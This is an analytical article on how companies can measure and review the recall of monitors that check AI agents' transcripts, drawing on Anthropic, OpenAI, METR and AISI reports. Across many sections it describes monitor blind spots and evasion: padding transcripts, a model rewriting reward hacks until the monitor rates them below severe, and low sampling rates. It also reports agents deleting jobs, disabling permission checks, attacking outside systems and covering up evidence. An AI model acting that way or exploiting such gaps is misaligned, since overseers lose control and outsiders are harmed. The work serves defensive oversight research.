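When a system's users change, old labels may no longer represent its traffic. Timm and colleagues' evaluators missed 33% of successful jailbreaks about biology and 11% of those about cyberattacks. If successful jailbreaks were split equally between the two subjects, the combined miss rate would be about 22%. If nine in ten concerned biology, it would be about 31%, even though the miss rate for each subject stayed the same.

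Users can also change gradually, without any event to prompt a new check. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDEMON*, a paper that first appeared in 2021, gave an early formal account of when to pay for new labels. They looked for a policy that minimises

L = cQ + R

where Q is the share of cases that experts label, c is the cost of a label and R is the average error in the estimate of the system's accuracy. Labelling more cases raises the first term and lowers the second.

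Ginart and colleagues compared three policies for collecting labels, including one that labels a batch at fixed intervals and one that collects labels only when software detects a change in the inputs. The change-triggered policy can fail without warning because the correct label can change while the inputs look the same. For example, if the company decides that deletions now need written confirmation, sessions with only spoken confirmation become failures although nothing about them is different. The researchers proved that this policy can't guarantee a useful limit on the error, however good the detector is.

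The paper's own policy, MLDEMON, uses the detector to adjust how often to label, but sets a maximum gap between labels. Across eight data streams, including spam email and photographs of faces with and without masks, it balanced the number of labels against error better overall than the other two policies.

MLDEMON's guarantee assumes that conditions change gradually, so it doesn't cover the sudden change when a company replaces its agent's model. MLDEMON also tracks accuracy, which would be 99.99% for a deletion monitor that never flagged anything. A company applying the idea would have to track recall and the false-alarm rate instead, run a full check at every release, and label small batches between releases.

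Later work has focused on getting more out of one round of labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* added intervals to the corrected rates of AI judges, Fiedler showed when those corrections fail to carry over to another model, and Kim calculated how many reviews to keep. None of the three gives a timetable for new labels. A company can set a rough one based on how quickly it needs to notice a problem. If two people label 100 random sessions a week, they will find about nine false claims a week, so collecting the 80 or so needed to recheck recall will take about nine weeks. If that is too long, the company has to label more sessions or sample by score.

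## Estimating how many rare failures are missed

Labelling 1,000 sessions is enough to check the false-claims monitor, because about 93 of them contain a false claim. Unauthorised deletions are roughly 900 times rarer. In the worked example, the deletion monitor flags 80 of the month's 100 failures, and the other 20 are among the 998,920 sessions it passes. Reviewers can confirm the 80, but the company has to estimate how many the monitor missed.

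### What a clean random sample proves

Suppose the reviewers spend a month's capacity reading 2,000 random sessions that the monitor passed. About one in 50,000 passed sessions contains a missed failure, so the reviewers have about a 4% chance of finding one. They will probably find nothing, and the company has to work out what that proves.

If a share p of the passed sessions contain a failure, the chance that n random sessions contain none is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper limit for p is the rate at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

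(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this formula the rule of three. For 2,000 clean sessions, the limit is 3/2,000, or 0.15%. At that rate, 998,920 sessions would include about 1,500 missed failures. The monitor's recall could then be as low as 80 out of 1,580, or 5%.

Finding one failure in 2,000 sessions wouldn't help much, because it would suggest about 500 misses in the month, 25 times the true number. To show that recall is at least 50%, the company would have to rule out more than 80 misses. That would mean reading about 37,500 sessions without finding a failure, which would take nearly 19 months. A sample that large would also have a better than even chance of including at least one of the real misses, and the company then couldn't rule out more than 80.

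Samples like this are better for detecting a monitor that fails often. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, describes one such check. Staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts that AI models had scored, and chose a substantial minority of them at random or by other methods that didn't depend on the scores. They saw few important misses. If 50 hours of reading covered 500 random transcripts and none contained a miss, the rule of three would still allow a miss rate of up to 0.6%. But Anthropic mainly wanted to know whether the scoring models were systematically covering for the model under test, which would probably have produced many misses.

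### Reading where the failures are likely to be

The upper limit on missed failures falls sharply if the company can exclude sessions in which the failure couldn't have happened. The storage log in the worked example lists 40,000 deletions a month, so at most 40,000 sessions contain one, and the monitor passed about 39,000 of those. If the reviewers draw their 2,000 sessions from this group, they have about a 65% chance of finding a missed failure. If they find none, the upper limit under the rule of three is 58 misses, so recall must be at least 58%, compared with the minimum of 5% that the same amount of reading gave before.

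All of this requires a complete log, because an unlogged deletion can't be in the sample. The failure must also leave a trace that software can search for, and bad advice, for example, doesn't.

When the company can't exclude any sessions, it can read more of the suspicious ones. Suppose 10,000 sessions that scored just below the monitor's threshold contain 15 of the 20 missed failures. If reviewers read 1,500 of these and 500 of the remaining 988,920, they will find about two failures on average and have about a 90% chance of finding at least one.

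To turn those findings into a total, the company has to weight them:

estimated misses = Σ (1/π)

The sum covers the failures that the reviewers found, and π is the chance that the session containing each failure was selected. In the suspicious group π is 0.15, so each failure found there counts as 6.7. In the other group π is about 0.0005, so a single failure would add almost 2,000 to the estimate. Even if all 500 sessions reviewed in that group were clean, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about 5,900 misses, which is four times as many as the simple random sample allowed. Weighted sampling therefore helps reviewers find missed failures and learn from them, but it is a poor way to set an upper limit on their number.

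The measure of suspicion shouldn't come only from the monitor, because a session that the monitor completely misreads will get a low score and reviewers will rarely see it. The company could also look for deletions without a confirmation ID, or for customers who ask about a missing file the next day.

### Seeded failures

Staff can create failures and count how many the pipeline catches, instead of searching for unknown ones. Anthropic has run such tests with models it trained to misbehave, a model prompted to act as a misaligned agent, attacks that staff wrote in an exercise, and real transcripts of reckless behaviour.

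For the worked example, engineers could copy a real session in which the customer confirmed a deletion, then remove the confirmation from both the transcript and the confirmation record. The rest of the session would stay realistic. If privacy terms forbid copying, they would have to use sessions from test accounts.

If the monitor flags 80 of 100 edited sessions but also 30 of the unedited originals, something other than the missing confirmation is triggering some of its flags.

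Seeds should enter the pipeline where real sessions do, before the software decides which sessions to examine. Giving them straight to the monitor tests only the monitor. One person should keep the list of seeds and step in before anyone suspends an account or contacts a customer because of a seed. The reviewers shouldn't know which sessions are seeds. A hundred seeds in one month would double the number of true failures they see, which could make them more alert. Adding eight or nine a month for a year would avoid this, but the combined result would be valid only if nobody changed the pipeline in that time.

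For each seed, the company records the last stage the seed reached and how long it took to get there. The company should count a seed as escalated only if the reviewer identified the planted failure, since the monitor may have flagged the session for an unrelated reason. The fraction of seeds escalated gives end-to-end recall, so the company doesn't have to multiply the rates for separate stages.

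If the monitor catches 80 of 100 seeds, the 95% interval for its recall is about 71% to 87%. Dividing the 80 confirmed real failures by those rates gives a total of 92 to 113 real failures, so the monitor missed between 12 and 33. The random sample of 2,000 sessions could only show that the number was at most 1,500. With 400 seeds and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 76% to 84%.

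These intervals allow only for chance. They say nothing about real failures unless the seeds resemble them.

### Testing the resemblance

Anthropic's results show how much recall can depend on the choice of seeds. One monitor, which reads only the model's output, including its reasoning, flagged 96% of a set of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model pursues a hidden side task, but only 72% of synthetic passages of misaligned reasoning. A second monitor, which also reads the prompts, flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous behaviour but only five of seven real transcripts that staff had picked out as reckless or a security risk. Seven cases are too few to prove that recall is lower on real transcripts (the interval is 36% to 92%), but the two misses are a reason to doubt the perfect score.

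Recall also depends on transcript length. The second monitor flagged 87% of the transcripts in MonitorBench Hard, a benchmark for monitors. This fell to 63% when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless transcript before them, and to 32% when it also added another 200,000 after them. Anthropic considers the last test less realistic, because in practice it runs the monitor many times during a session. Even so, a company that seeds failures only in short sessions will probably overestimate recall on long ones.

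A company will also underestimate how many failures it misses if its seeded failures make no attempt at concealment and the real ones do. Anthropic ran a key part of its training monitor on known reward hacks and found that it reliably detected about 90% of them. When Mythos Preview rewrote detected examples once to make them less conspicuous, the monitor still rated them all as severe. After up to 50 edits guided by the monitor's reasoning, about 40% fell below that level. Anthropic calls the repeated editing unrealistically adversarial, since it doesn't train its models against this monitor. Unconcealed seeds are a fair test for failures such as an agent deleting files because it misread a request, but they are too easy to represent deliberate sabotage.

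A company can check whether seeded failures resemble real ones with a blind comparison, much as OpenAI did for its simulated tool responses. Judges see pairs containing one seed and one confirmed real failure, and pick the one they think is artificial. Getting about 40 of 80 pairs right is no better than chance. If they get 70 right, they can usually explain how they recognized the seeds, and engineers can fix those flaws. However, the monitor caught most of the confirmed failures, so seeds can pass this test and still differ from the failures the monitor missed.

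The mix of seeds also needs checking. Suppose 80 of the seeds are short sessions and 20 are long, and the monitor catches 72 of the short ones and 14 of the long. Its overall recall on seeds is 86%, so 80 confirmed real failures would imply a total of about 93. But if 45 of those 80 came from short sessions and 35 from long ones, the company should correct each group separately, which gives 45 / 0.9 = 50 failures in short sessions and 35 / 0.7 = 50 in long ones, or 100 in all. The 86% recall was too high because the seeds contained too many short sessions.

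No adjustment can account for kinds of failure that nobody thought to seed. To learn about those, the company needs real cases that it found some other way.

### Comparing two detectors

If two detectors examine the same sessions, the overlap between their findings can be used to estimate how many failures both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

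Suppose the monitor finds 80 true failures and a second detector finds 60, with 48 in both lists. The monitor found 48 of the second detector's 60, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all failures, the total must be 80 / 0.8, or 100. In general:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) / found by both

Here the estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. The two detectors together found 92 different failures, so they missed an estimated eight. Allowing for chance, the interval for the total is about 92 to 108.

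The calculation assumes that the second detector is no more likely to catch a failure the monitor caught than any other failure. This assumption fails if the detectors share a blind spot. Suppose both miss deletions in folders named "old", so their findings are concentrated among the remaining failures and the overlap rises to 56. The estimate becomes 80 × 60 / 56, or about 86, although there are still 100 failures. The company would think that only two had escaped both detectors, when 16 had. The larger overlap would also narrow the interval to about 84 to 89, making the estimate look more precise even though the interval excludes the true number.

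Detectors that specialise in different failures cause the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. If the overlap were 40, the estimate would be 120, even though the two detectors had found all 100 failures between them.

The company should therefore choose detectors that work from different evidence. An AI judge that reads transcripts and a rule that checks the storage log for confirmation IDs are a better pair than two AI judges with similar instructions. People must confirm what both detectors find, because a false alarm from either would distort the estimate.

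Running a new detector over old records doesn't by itself show how many failures were missed. Anthropic did this for the 11 months in which flags on contractors' conversations went unlogged. The Next Web reports that the new detector, Claude Sonnet 5, flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, 62 flagged transcripts did not come from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke harmful answers), and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

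That is mildly reassuring, but we can't calculate the overlap without the original flags. The red-teaming conversations could have been used instead, because they are in effect seeded failures. If Anthropic knew how many of them contained dangerous requests, the share of those that Claude Sonnet 5 flagged would estimate its recall.

### Evidence from outside the pipeline

None of these methods can count failures in sessions that nobody recorded. Other people or systems may still notice the effects.

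One such case at Anthropic closely resembles the worked example. According to rud.is, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Staff discovered the unmonitored agents only because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

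A separate security system can also detect failures. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test on 28 July 2026. The investigation found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. According to rud.is, AISI had run the challenge used in that test 122 times between 25 and 28 July, and ten runs included such actions. The security team therefore noticed the problem within about three days of the first run.

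Anthropic took much longer to learn that its own models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't begin reviewing the transcripts until 23 July. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted in a letter that this was two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. His office argued that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The timing supports that criticism, though a later routine check might still have caught them.

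Complaints are usually the largest outside source. Anthropic says it often learns of strange behaviour from thumbs-down ratings, emails and social media posts, and that staff find problems when they review a model's code and research. The company in the worked example gets 400 complaints a month about missing files. Suppose staff check each one against the storage log and find that unauthorised deletions caused 30. If the monitor had already flagged 24 of the 30, its recall on these failures is 80%, with an interval of about 63% to 90%.

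Complaints act here as a second detector, so they can miss the same failures as the monitor. Customers are more likely to notice 300 missing files than one, and the monitor may also catch large deletions more easily. If so, the 80% estimate is too high. But the monitor certainly missed six failures. Adding the 80 it caught gives at least 86, so recall can't be above 93%. The six are also real examples of what the monitor misses, so they are the best available models for new seeds.

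An absence of complaints is much weaker evidence. Customers can't report a deletion they haven't noticed, and staff may not report one they assume somebody else has seen.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

GovAI examined how well AI companies have measured their monitoring of internal agents. It knows of only Anthropic and OpenAI having published anything about this monitoring. Both use what GovAI calls synthetic attacks, which are seeded failures containing harmful actions a misaligned model might take.

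GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge how effective either company's monitoring is overall. Most of Anthropic's published rates cover only the monitor's flags, not the later filters and human review.

OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged, which would imply under the two-detector formula that the monitor missed nothing. But if employees notice only obvious cases, they and the monitor may miss the same subtle ones. Even if employees noticed subtle failures as readily as obvious ones, if they had flagged only 20 transcripts, the monitor could still miss up to about 15% of such cases by the rule of three.

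GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: coverage by type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach reviewers, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the detection lag. It also recommends making the synthetic attacks similar to the real ones companies might face. Otherwise the two shares are little help in estimating how many real attacks would be missed. Companies should also publish the number of synthetic attacks, because a percentage based on a handful of cases can look more precise than it is.

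Despite the gap that GovAI describes, Anthropic's April 2026 risk assessment reports one small test of how often its later filters keep synthetic attacks. Anthropic inserted five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and the filters surfaced four. They discard 95% of the monitor's flags, so keeping four of the five is good evidence that they don't discard at random. But the interval for the share of attacks they keep is about 38% to 96%. The test also covered only one of the two monitors' pipelines, and Anthropic regularly changes the filters without checking the effect on recall.

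This stage also missed real failures. Mythos Preview twice mass-deleted jobs on a computing cluster, apparently by accident. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the later stage passed neither on to a researcher, probably because it focuses on more dangerous behaviour. The pipeline did surface several of the model's most important dangerous actions, along with some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. Recall for one kind of failure therefore can't be used to estimate recall for another.

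Anthropic's next risk report, in August, left much of this unresolved. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the company said it hadn't extensively evaluated the summaries its pipeline produces or the human review that follows. Outside testers have also found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the company hadn't known about, and it has since fixed some of them.

The August report gave more detail about coverage. According to rud.is, the sampling rates were 25% for important tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% for other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If calls are sampled at random, a monitor is almost certain to examine at least one call in a run of 50 at the 25% rate, but has only about a 10% chance of doing so at the 0.2% rate. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in traffic sampled at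 the lower rate, according to rud.is. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. This should improve coverage but doesn't by itself establish the monitor's recall.

OpenAI's figure of less than 0.1% unmonitored traffic has a similar limitation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the company's chain-of-thought monitors didn't run on the cybersecurity tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. This is why GovAI asks for a separate figure for each type of deployment.

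Anthropic argues that imperfect recall may be good enough because a misaligned model would probably act more than once, and catching one attempt could expose the rest. If each attempt had a 55% chance of reaching someone who could respond to it, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts would do so is 91%.

Anthropic supports this with a calculation. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to attack and the same probability of attacking at each one. Even at the probability that makes exactly one attack most likely, the chance of exactly one is only about 37% when n is large. The chance of no attacks is also about 37%, so among models with this probability that attack at least once, about 58% attack exactly once. Repetition helps much more against a model that attacks often than against one that rarely does.

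The argument also assumes that the monitor has an independent chance of catching each attempt. If all the attempts exploit the same blind spot, the monitor will miss every one. Accidental failures can also share a cause. If the 20 missed deletions in the worked example have the same causes as the 80 that the monitor catches, engineers can prevent both by fixing those causes. But if all 20 come from a cause that the monitor never detects, they will recur every month while the measured recall stays at 80%.

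## Reviewing a missed failure after the event

In the worked example, customers' complaints revealed six unauthorised deletions that the monitor had missed. The company then has to find out how they escaped and whether it was wrong to rely on the monitor. A review of such a case has six steps:

1. State the failure, and what the company had claimed the substitute would catch.
2. Secure records that don't depend on the monitor.
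3. Build a timeline from the first detectable sign to the first action.
4. Locate the point where the failure escaped.
5. Search for similar cases.
6. Decide whether the substitute was adequate.

### The claim, the records and the timeline

The claim about what the monitor would catch should come from a document written before the failure. If the monitoring plan listed "unauthorised deletions", the company can't decide afterwards that this meant only bulk deletions. If the plan never mentioned bad tax advice, reviewers shouldn't fault the monitor for missing some, though they may ask why nothing else covered it.

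Staff secure the records by switching off automatic deletion and then copying the storage log, the confirmation records and the customer's complaint. The monitor's output can't establish what happened, because the monitor may have misread the session or never received it. The other records may also need checking. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat their logging and monitoring tools as security-critical, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

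Staff should also save the monitor as it was at the time of the failure, including its instructions, threshold, exclusions and later filters. Engineers may rush to repair it, and without a saved copy nobody can rerun the version that missed the failure.

For the timeline, suppose a customer asks the agent to tidy up duplicate invoices, and it deletes 300 originals.

| Point in the timeline | Time | Record |
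|---|---|---|
| First detectable sign: a deletion without a confirmation | 3 March, 10:04 | Storage log and confirmation records |
| First flag: the monitor's overnight run | 3 March, 23:40 | Monitor's output |
| First human awareness: an engineer reads the customer's complaint | 17 March, 09:15 | Complaint system |
| First action: the engineer turns off the agent's deletion tool | 17 March, 16:15 | Change log |

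The company took just over 14 days to act, and more than 13 of those days passed between the flag and the complaint. A faster monitor would have saved less than 14 hours, so the reviewers should look at what happened to the flag. They find that a later filter gave it a low priority and discarded it.

The first detectable sign has to come from a record the company was already collecting. If the company only began saving confirmations in April, nobody could have spotted the missing one on 3 March, and the earliest sign would be in the transcript.

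### Six places where a miss can arise

The reviewers trace the failed session through the pipeline to find the stage where it was lost. This can happen at any of five stages. A failure can also pass through all five and reach someone too late.

| Place of the miss | Invented example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Workload not covered | The agent deletes files through a trial version of the product that engineers never connected to the monitor | Connect it, or remove its permission to delete |
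| Evidence not recorded | A script deletes the files, and the transcript shows only that the agent started the script | Record file activity as well |
| Recorded but not flagged | The customer asks for a list of old files, the agent deletes them, and the monitor scores the session as harmless | Improve the monitor or add a different method, then measure recall again |
| Flagged but filtered out | An exclusion hides all deletions in folders named "temp", where one customer keeps contracts | Narrow the exclusion and run seeded failures through the filters |
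| Seen by a person and dismissed | A reviewer with 60 flags left to read accepts the agent's statement that the customer agreed | Show the confirmation record beside each flag, shorten the queue and test reviewers with seeds |
| Found too late | A reviewer confirms the failure after 40 days, but the company keeps backups for 30 | Check before the deletion, review sooner or keep backups longer |

Some of these places are easy to confuse. If the monitor crashed on the night of 3 March, the session would have no flag, just as if the monitor had read it and found nothing wrong. A crash is a gap in coverage, which changing the monitor's instructions wouldn't fix. Telling the two cases apart requires a log of which sessions the monitor read.

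An AI model may also give different results on the same transcript each time it is run. If the reviewers rerun the saved monitor ten times on a session it missed and it flags the session six times, the miss was partly bad luck. Running the monitor three times on every session, and flagging the session if any run does, would catch about 94% of such cases (1 − 0.4³) if the runs were independent, but it would also raise more false alarms.

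Repairing the stage that lost the session doesn't guarantee that the later stages would have worked. If the session was missed because its workload wasn't covered, then even after the repair, the monitor would have to flag a similar failure, the later filters would have to keep it, and the human reviewers would have to recognize it. At the rates used earlier for those stages, the chance that it would be escalated is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85, or about 61%. The people reviewing the miss should send a copy of the failed session through the rest of the pipeline before they close the case.

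The search for similar cases can start at the same stage. In the worked example, the later filters discard 508 flags a month, eight of them true. Over six months, that comes to about 3,050 sessions, including 48 failures, and the company's reviewers could read them all in about six weeks. They should then look for the same cause elsewhere, such as in other products that use the same filter. Another company's failure can also be a reason to search. According to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

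### Two verdicts on the substitute

People who ask whether a monitor was adequate may be asking either of two questions:

- **Was it reasonable?** Given what the company knew beforehand, was this an acceptable substitute for human review?
- **Was it capable?** Could the substitute, as installed, have detected this failure in time for someone to act?

A company can have good reasons for relying on a monitor that couldn't have caught a particular failure. Suppose the company had measured 80% recall with seeded failures, knew that customers could restore their files and accepted 20 missed deletions a month. If the agent then deletes files in a way that nobody had thought to seed and the monitor can't detect, the choice was still reasonable. Now suppose the company never tested its monitor, but the monitor flagged the session and a reviewer dismissed the flag. The monitor was capable of detecting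 the failure, but the company had no good grounds for relying on it.

Merging the verdicts on reasonableness and capability leads to bad decisions. A company that asks only whether its choice was reasonable may clear everyone involved and keep a monitor that will miss the next such failure. If it asks only about the monitor's capability, it may punish staff for a sound decision that turned out badly. A verdict that the original choice was reasonable also doesn't cover leaving the monitor unchanged for another year. The company now knows about the weakness, so that would be a new decision, which reviewers would have to judge on the new evidence.

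A single miss is weak evidence that the company overstated the monitor's recall. If the monitor has 80% recall and there are 100 failures a month, the company should expect 20 misses a month. If the company had claimed 99% recall, it should expect one, and the chance of five or more would be under 1% if misses are independent. Five confirmed misses in a month would therefore be strong evidence against the 99% claim.

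### Hindsight bias

Reviewers who know that a failure happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it especially distorts reviewers' judgment of whether earlier decisions were reasonable.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how hindsight bias affects judgements of blame. Some participants decided whether a city should take precautions against a flood that might damage a property. Others received parallel evidence as if in a trial after the flood had happened, and decided whether the city had been negligent. About three-quarters of the first group concluded that a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions, but a majority of the second group found the city negligent for not taking them. A procedure meant to counteract the bias made no significant difference.

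The experiment concerned floods, so the size of the effect may differ for engineers judging a monitor. But it suggests that warning reviewers about hindsight isn't enough. A better method is to use reviewers who don't know the outcome. The company could give them the monitoring plan and test results as they stood on 2 March, mixed with plans for several other products, and ask which plans they would approve. If they approve the failed plan as readily as the others, it is hard to call it unreasonable. Such reviewers are difficult to find after a famous incident, because people in the field already know what happened.

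Reviewers should read each warning alongside the others staff sent at about the same time, because a single message can look damning by itself. For example, an engineer may have written in February that the filter might discard real failures. If staff sent 40 other warnings that month, each about a different risk, the company could reasonably have put this one off. The delay would be harder to justify if there were only two others.

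### Running a fair backtest

In a backtest, engineers run a monitor on past records to see what it would have flagged. Reviewers can use a backtest to judge whether the old monitor could have caught the failure and whether a proposed replacement would do better. The result is easy to distort because everyone knows which session the monitor is supposed to catch.

Engineers should choose the monitor's instructions and threshold using other sessions, and write both down, before running the monitor on the incident. Otherwise, they may find a version that flags the incident by chance. Suppose they try 20 versions of the instructions, each of which flags 5% of sessions more or less at random. The chance that at least one version flags the incident is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, although none of them can recognise a failure. The monitor should also receive only what was available at the time of the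 incident. An AI model trained after a well-publicised incident may have read about it, which would make the test too easy.

The engineers should also run the monitor on ordinary sessions, because a monitor that flags everything will catch any incident. They can use a full month of traffic or a random sample large enough to estimate the false-alarm rate.

A rule that flags any session with exactly 300 deleted invoices would catch the example incident and perhaps nothing else, so the test should also include earlier confirmed failures and new seeds that the engineers haven't used for tuning.

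Reviewers can test whether staff would have acted on the alert by putting it, in its original format, into an ordinary queue and giving the queue to people who don't know about the incident. If four out of ten escalate it, the alert probably would not have been enough to make staff act. Ten people give only a rough estimate (the 95% interval is 17% to 69%), but this is still better than asking someone who knows the outcome whether they would have noticed.

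#### A monitor that "catches" the incident

Suppose engineers propose a new monitor after the invoice deletion. At its intended threshold, it flags about 1,000 sessions a month and misses the incident. They lower the threshold just enough to catch the incident, and the monitor then flags 50,000 of the month's 1,000,000 sessions. They could truthfully report that it catches the incident.

Flagging the incident would have made no practical difference. There would have been 50,000 flagged sessions a month, and the reviewers can read 2,000. If they chose sessions at random, they would have had a 4% chance of reaching the incident. If they started with the most suspicious sessions, they would have had no chance, because the incident would have ranked last. To read every flagged session, the company would need 25 times as many reviewers.

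A company that switched to the new monitor at the lower threshold would also find far fewer other failures. Even if the new monitor's 50,000 flags included 95 of the month's 100 unauthorised deletions, a random sample of 2,000 flags would contain about four of those deletions. The existing monitor's flags contain 80, and the reviewers can read all of its flags.

The wider list could still be useful if a second filter shortened it. Suppose the storage log shows a deletion without a confirmation ID in only 1,500 of the 50,000 sessions, including the one with the incident. The reviewers could read all 1,500. But the engineers thought of this combination because they knew about the incident, so they would have to test it on failures from other months before anyone relied on it.

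### Who should review, and with what access

The people who built the monitor have to explain how it works, but they have an interest in finding that nobody could have foreseen the miss. For an ordinary failure, someone from another team can lead the review. When a failure harms outsiders, or when the company's management chose to accept the risk, the review needs someone management doesn't control.

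Reviewers need different access for each verdict. To judge whether the substitute was reasonable, they need the dated test results, the staff warnings, the reasons for accepting the risk and interviews with the people involved. To judge whether it was capable, they need the saved monitor, the records it received and enough ordinary traffic for a backtest.

An outside investigation can be thorough without supplying either verdict. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood Research transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and the researchers took no payment. But their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, and excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI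 also limited the work to one week of a two-month episode, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

The investigators relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that the analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. An AI model that reads evidence for an investigation is itself a substitute for human review, so investigators should test it as they would a monitor. They could, for example, have people mark 50 important events in a sample of transcripts, then count how many the model reports.

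### METR's proposals for root-cause investigations

On 28 July 2026, before the results of the Hugging Face investigation were published, METR set out what an independent investigation should cover. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the plan. Companies would keep a systematic record of incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. Companies would have to be selective, because a METR report in May had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

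METR divides the questions into two groups. The first is about the behaviour itself: which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning developed. Investigators would also ask whether the agents deceived people, colluded, or would have gone further in other circumstances. The second group is about causes, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly and whether the developer's planned repairs would fix the cause.

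To answer them, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct the incident
- interview staff
- run classifiers over the training data, to see how often similar incidents occurred during training

The most thorough investigations would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones so that the basic facts can be published sooner.

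Running the models matters because a harmful action can have an innocent explanation. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, observes that researchers investigating worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. The cause also determines whether the company needs to test the repaired monitor with seeds that involve concealment.

As The Decoder describes them, METR's questions are mostly about why an agent misbehaved, so an investigator could answer nearly all of them without learning why the monitor missed the behaviour. A review of the monitoring would also need the flags, filter settings and reviewers' decisions. METR examines monitoring separately. In October it reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. Such an exercise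 can show what a monitor can detect, but it doesn't explain how the monitor missed a particular incident.

### The comparison with air accidents

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a US federal body to investigate serious AI incidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air accidents. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they point out that the NTSB can compel evidence, confer with employees and hire outside experts, and that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. They argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do this for AI. As far as they know, everyone who examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent.

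They also propose limits to protect developers. An investigation would open only after a clearly defined trigger and would cover only that incident. The law would protect certain confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies don't face several inquiries at once.

The scope of air-accident reports matters here as much as the legal powers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, calls aviation the gold standard because its investigators almost always study the chain of organisational decisions behind a technical failure, such as those about maintenance schedules and training. In the invoice case, an aviation-style report would go beyond the filter that discarded the flag and cover who approved the filter, whether anyone had tested its effect on recall and why nobody reviewed the discarded flags.

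Unlike crash investigators, AI investigators can rerun the event, putting an agent in the same situation hundreds of times, but only if the developer keeps the model available. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so the outside researchers couldn't query it. Digital records are also easier to destroy than wreckage. A duty to preserve the records, the model and the monitor's settings may therefore be the most urgent part of the proposal, since investigators can obtain other powers later but can't recover lost evidence.

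### Why companies limit access

Companies give several reasons for restricting outside reviewers. The evaluator Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI will also choose which staff Apollo can speak to. (The publisher of Mother Jones has sued OpenAI.)

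METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, mainly out of concern that it would speed up competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

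These are better reasons for limiting what investigators publish than for limiting what they see. Anthropic let METR examine the evidence and then redacted the report. METR kept the right to state whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers could at least tell which conclusions they had to take on trust. Investigators may not know what is missing if a company withholds the evidence from them.

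In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. After a missed failure, a company could often publish the timeline, where the miss occurred, the monitor's recall and the number of flags without revealing how it trains its models. It has a stronger case for keeping a blind spot secret until engineers have fixed it, because an attacker could exploit the details.

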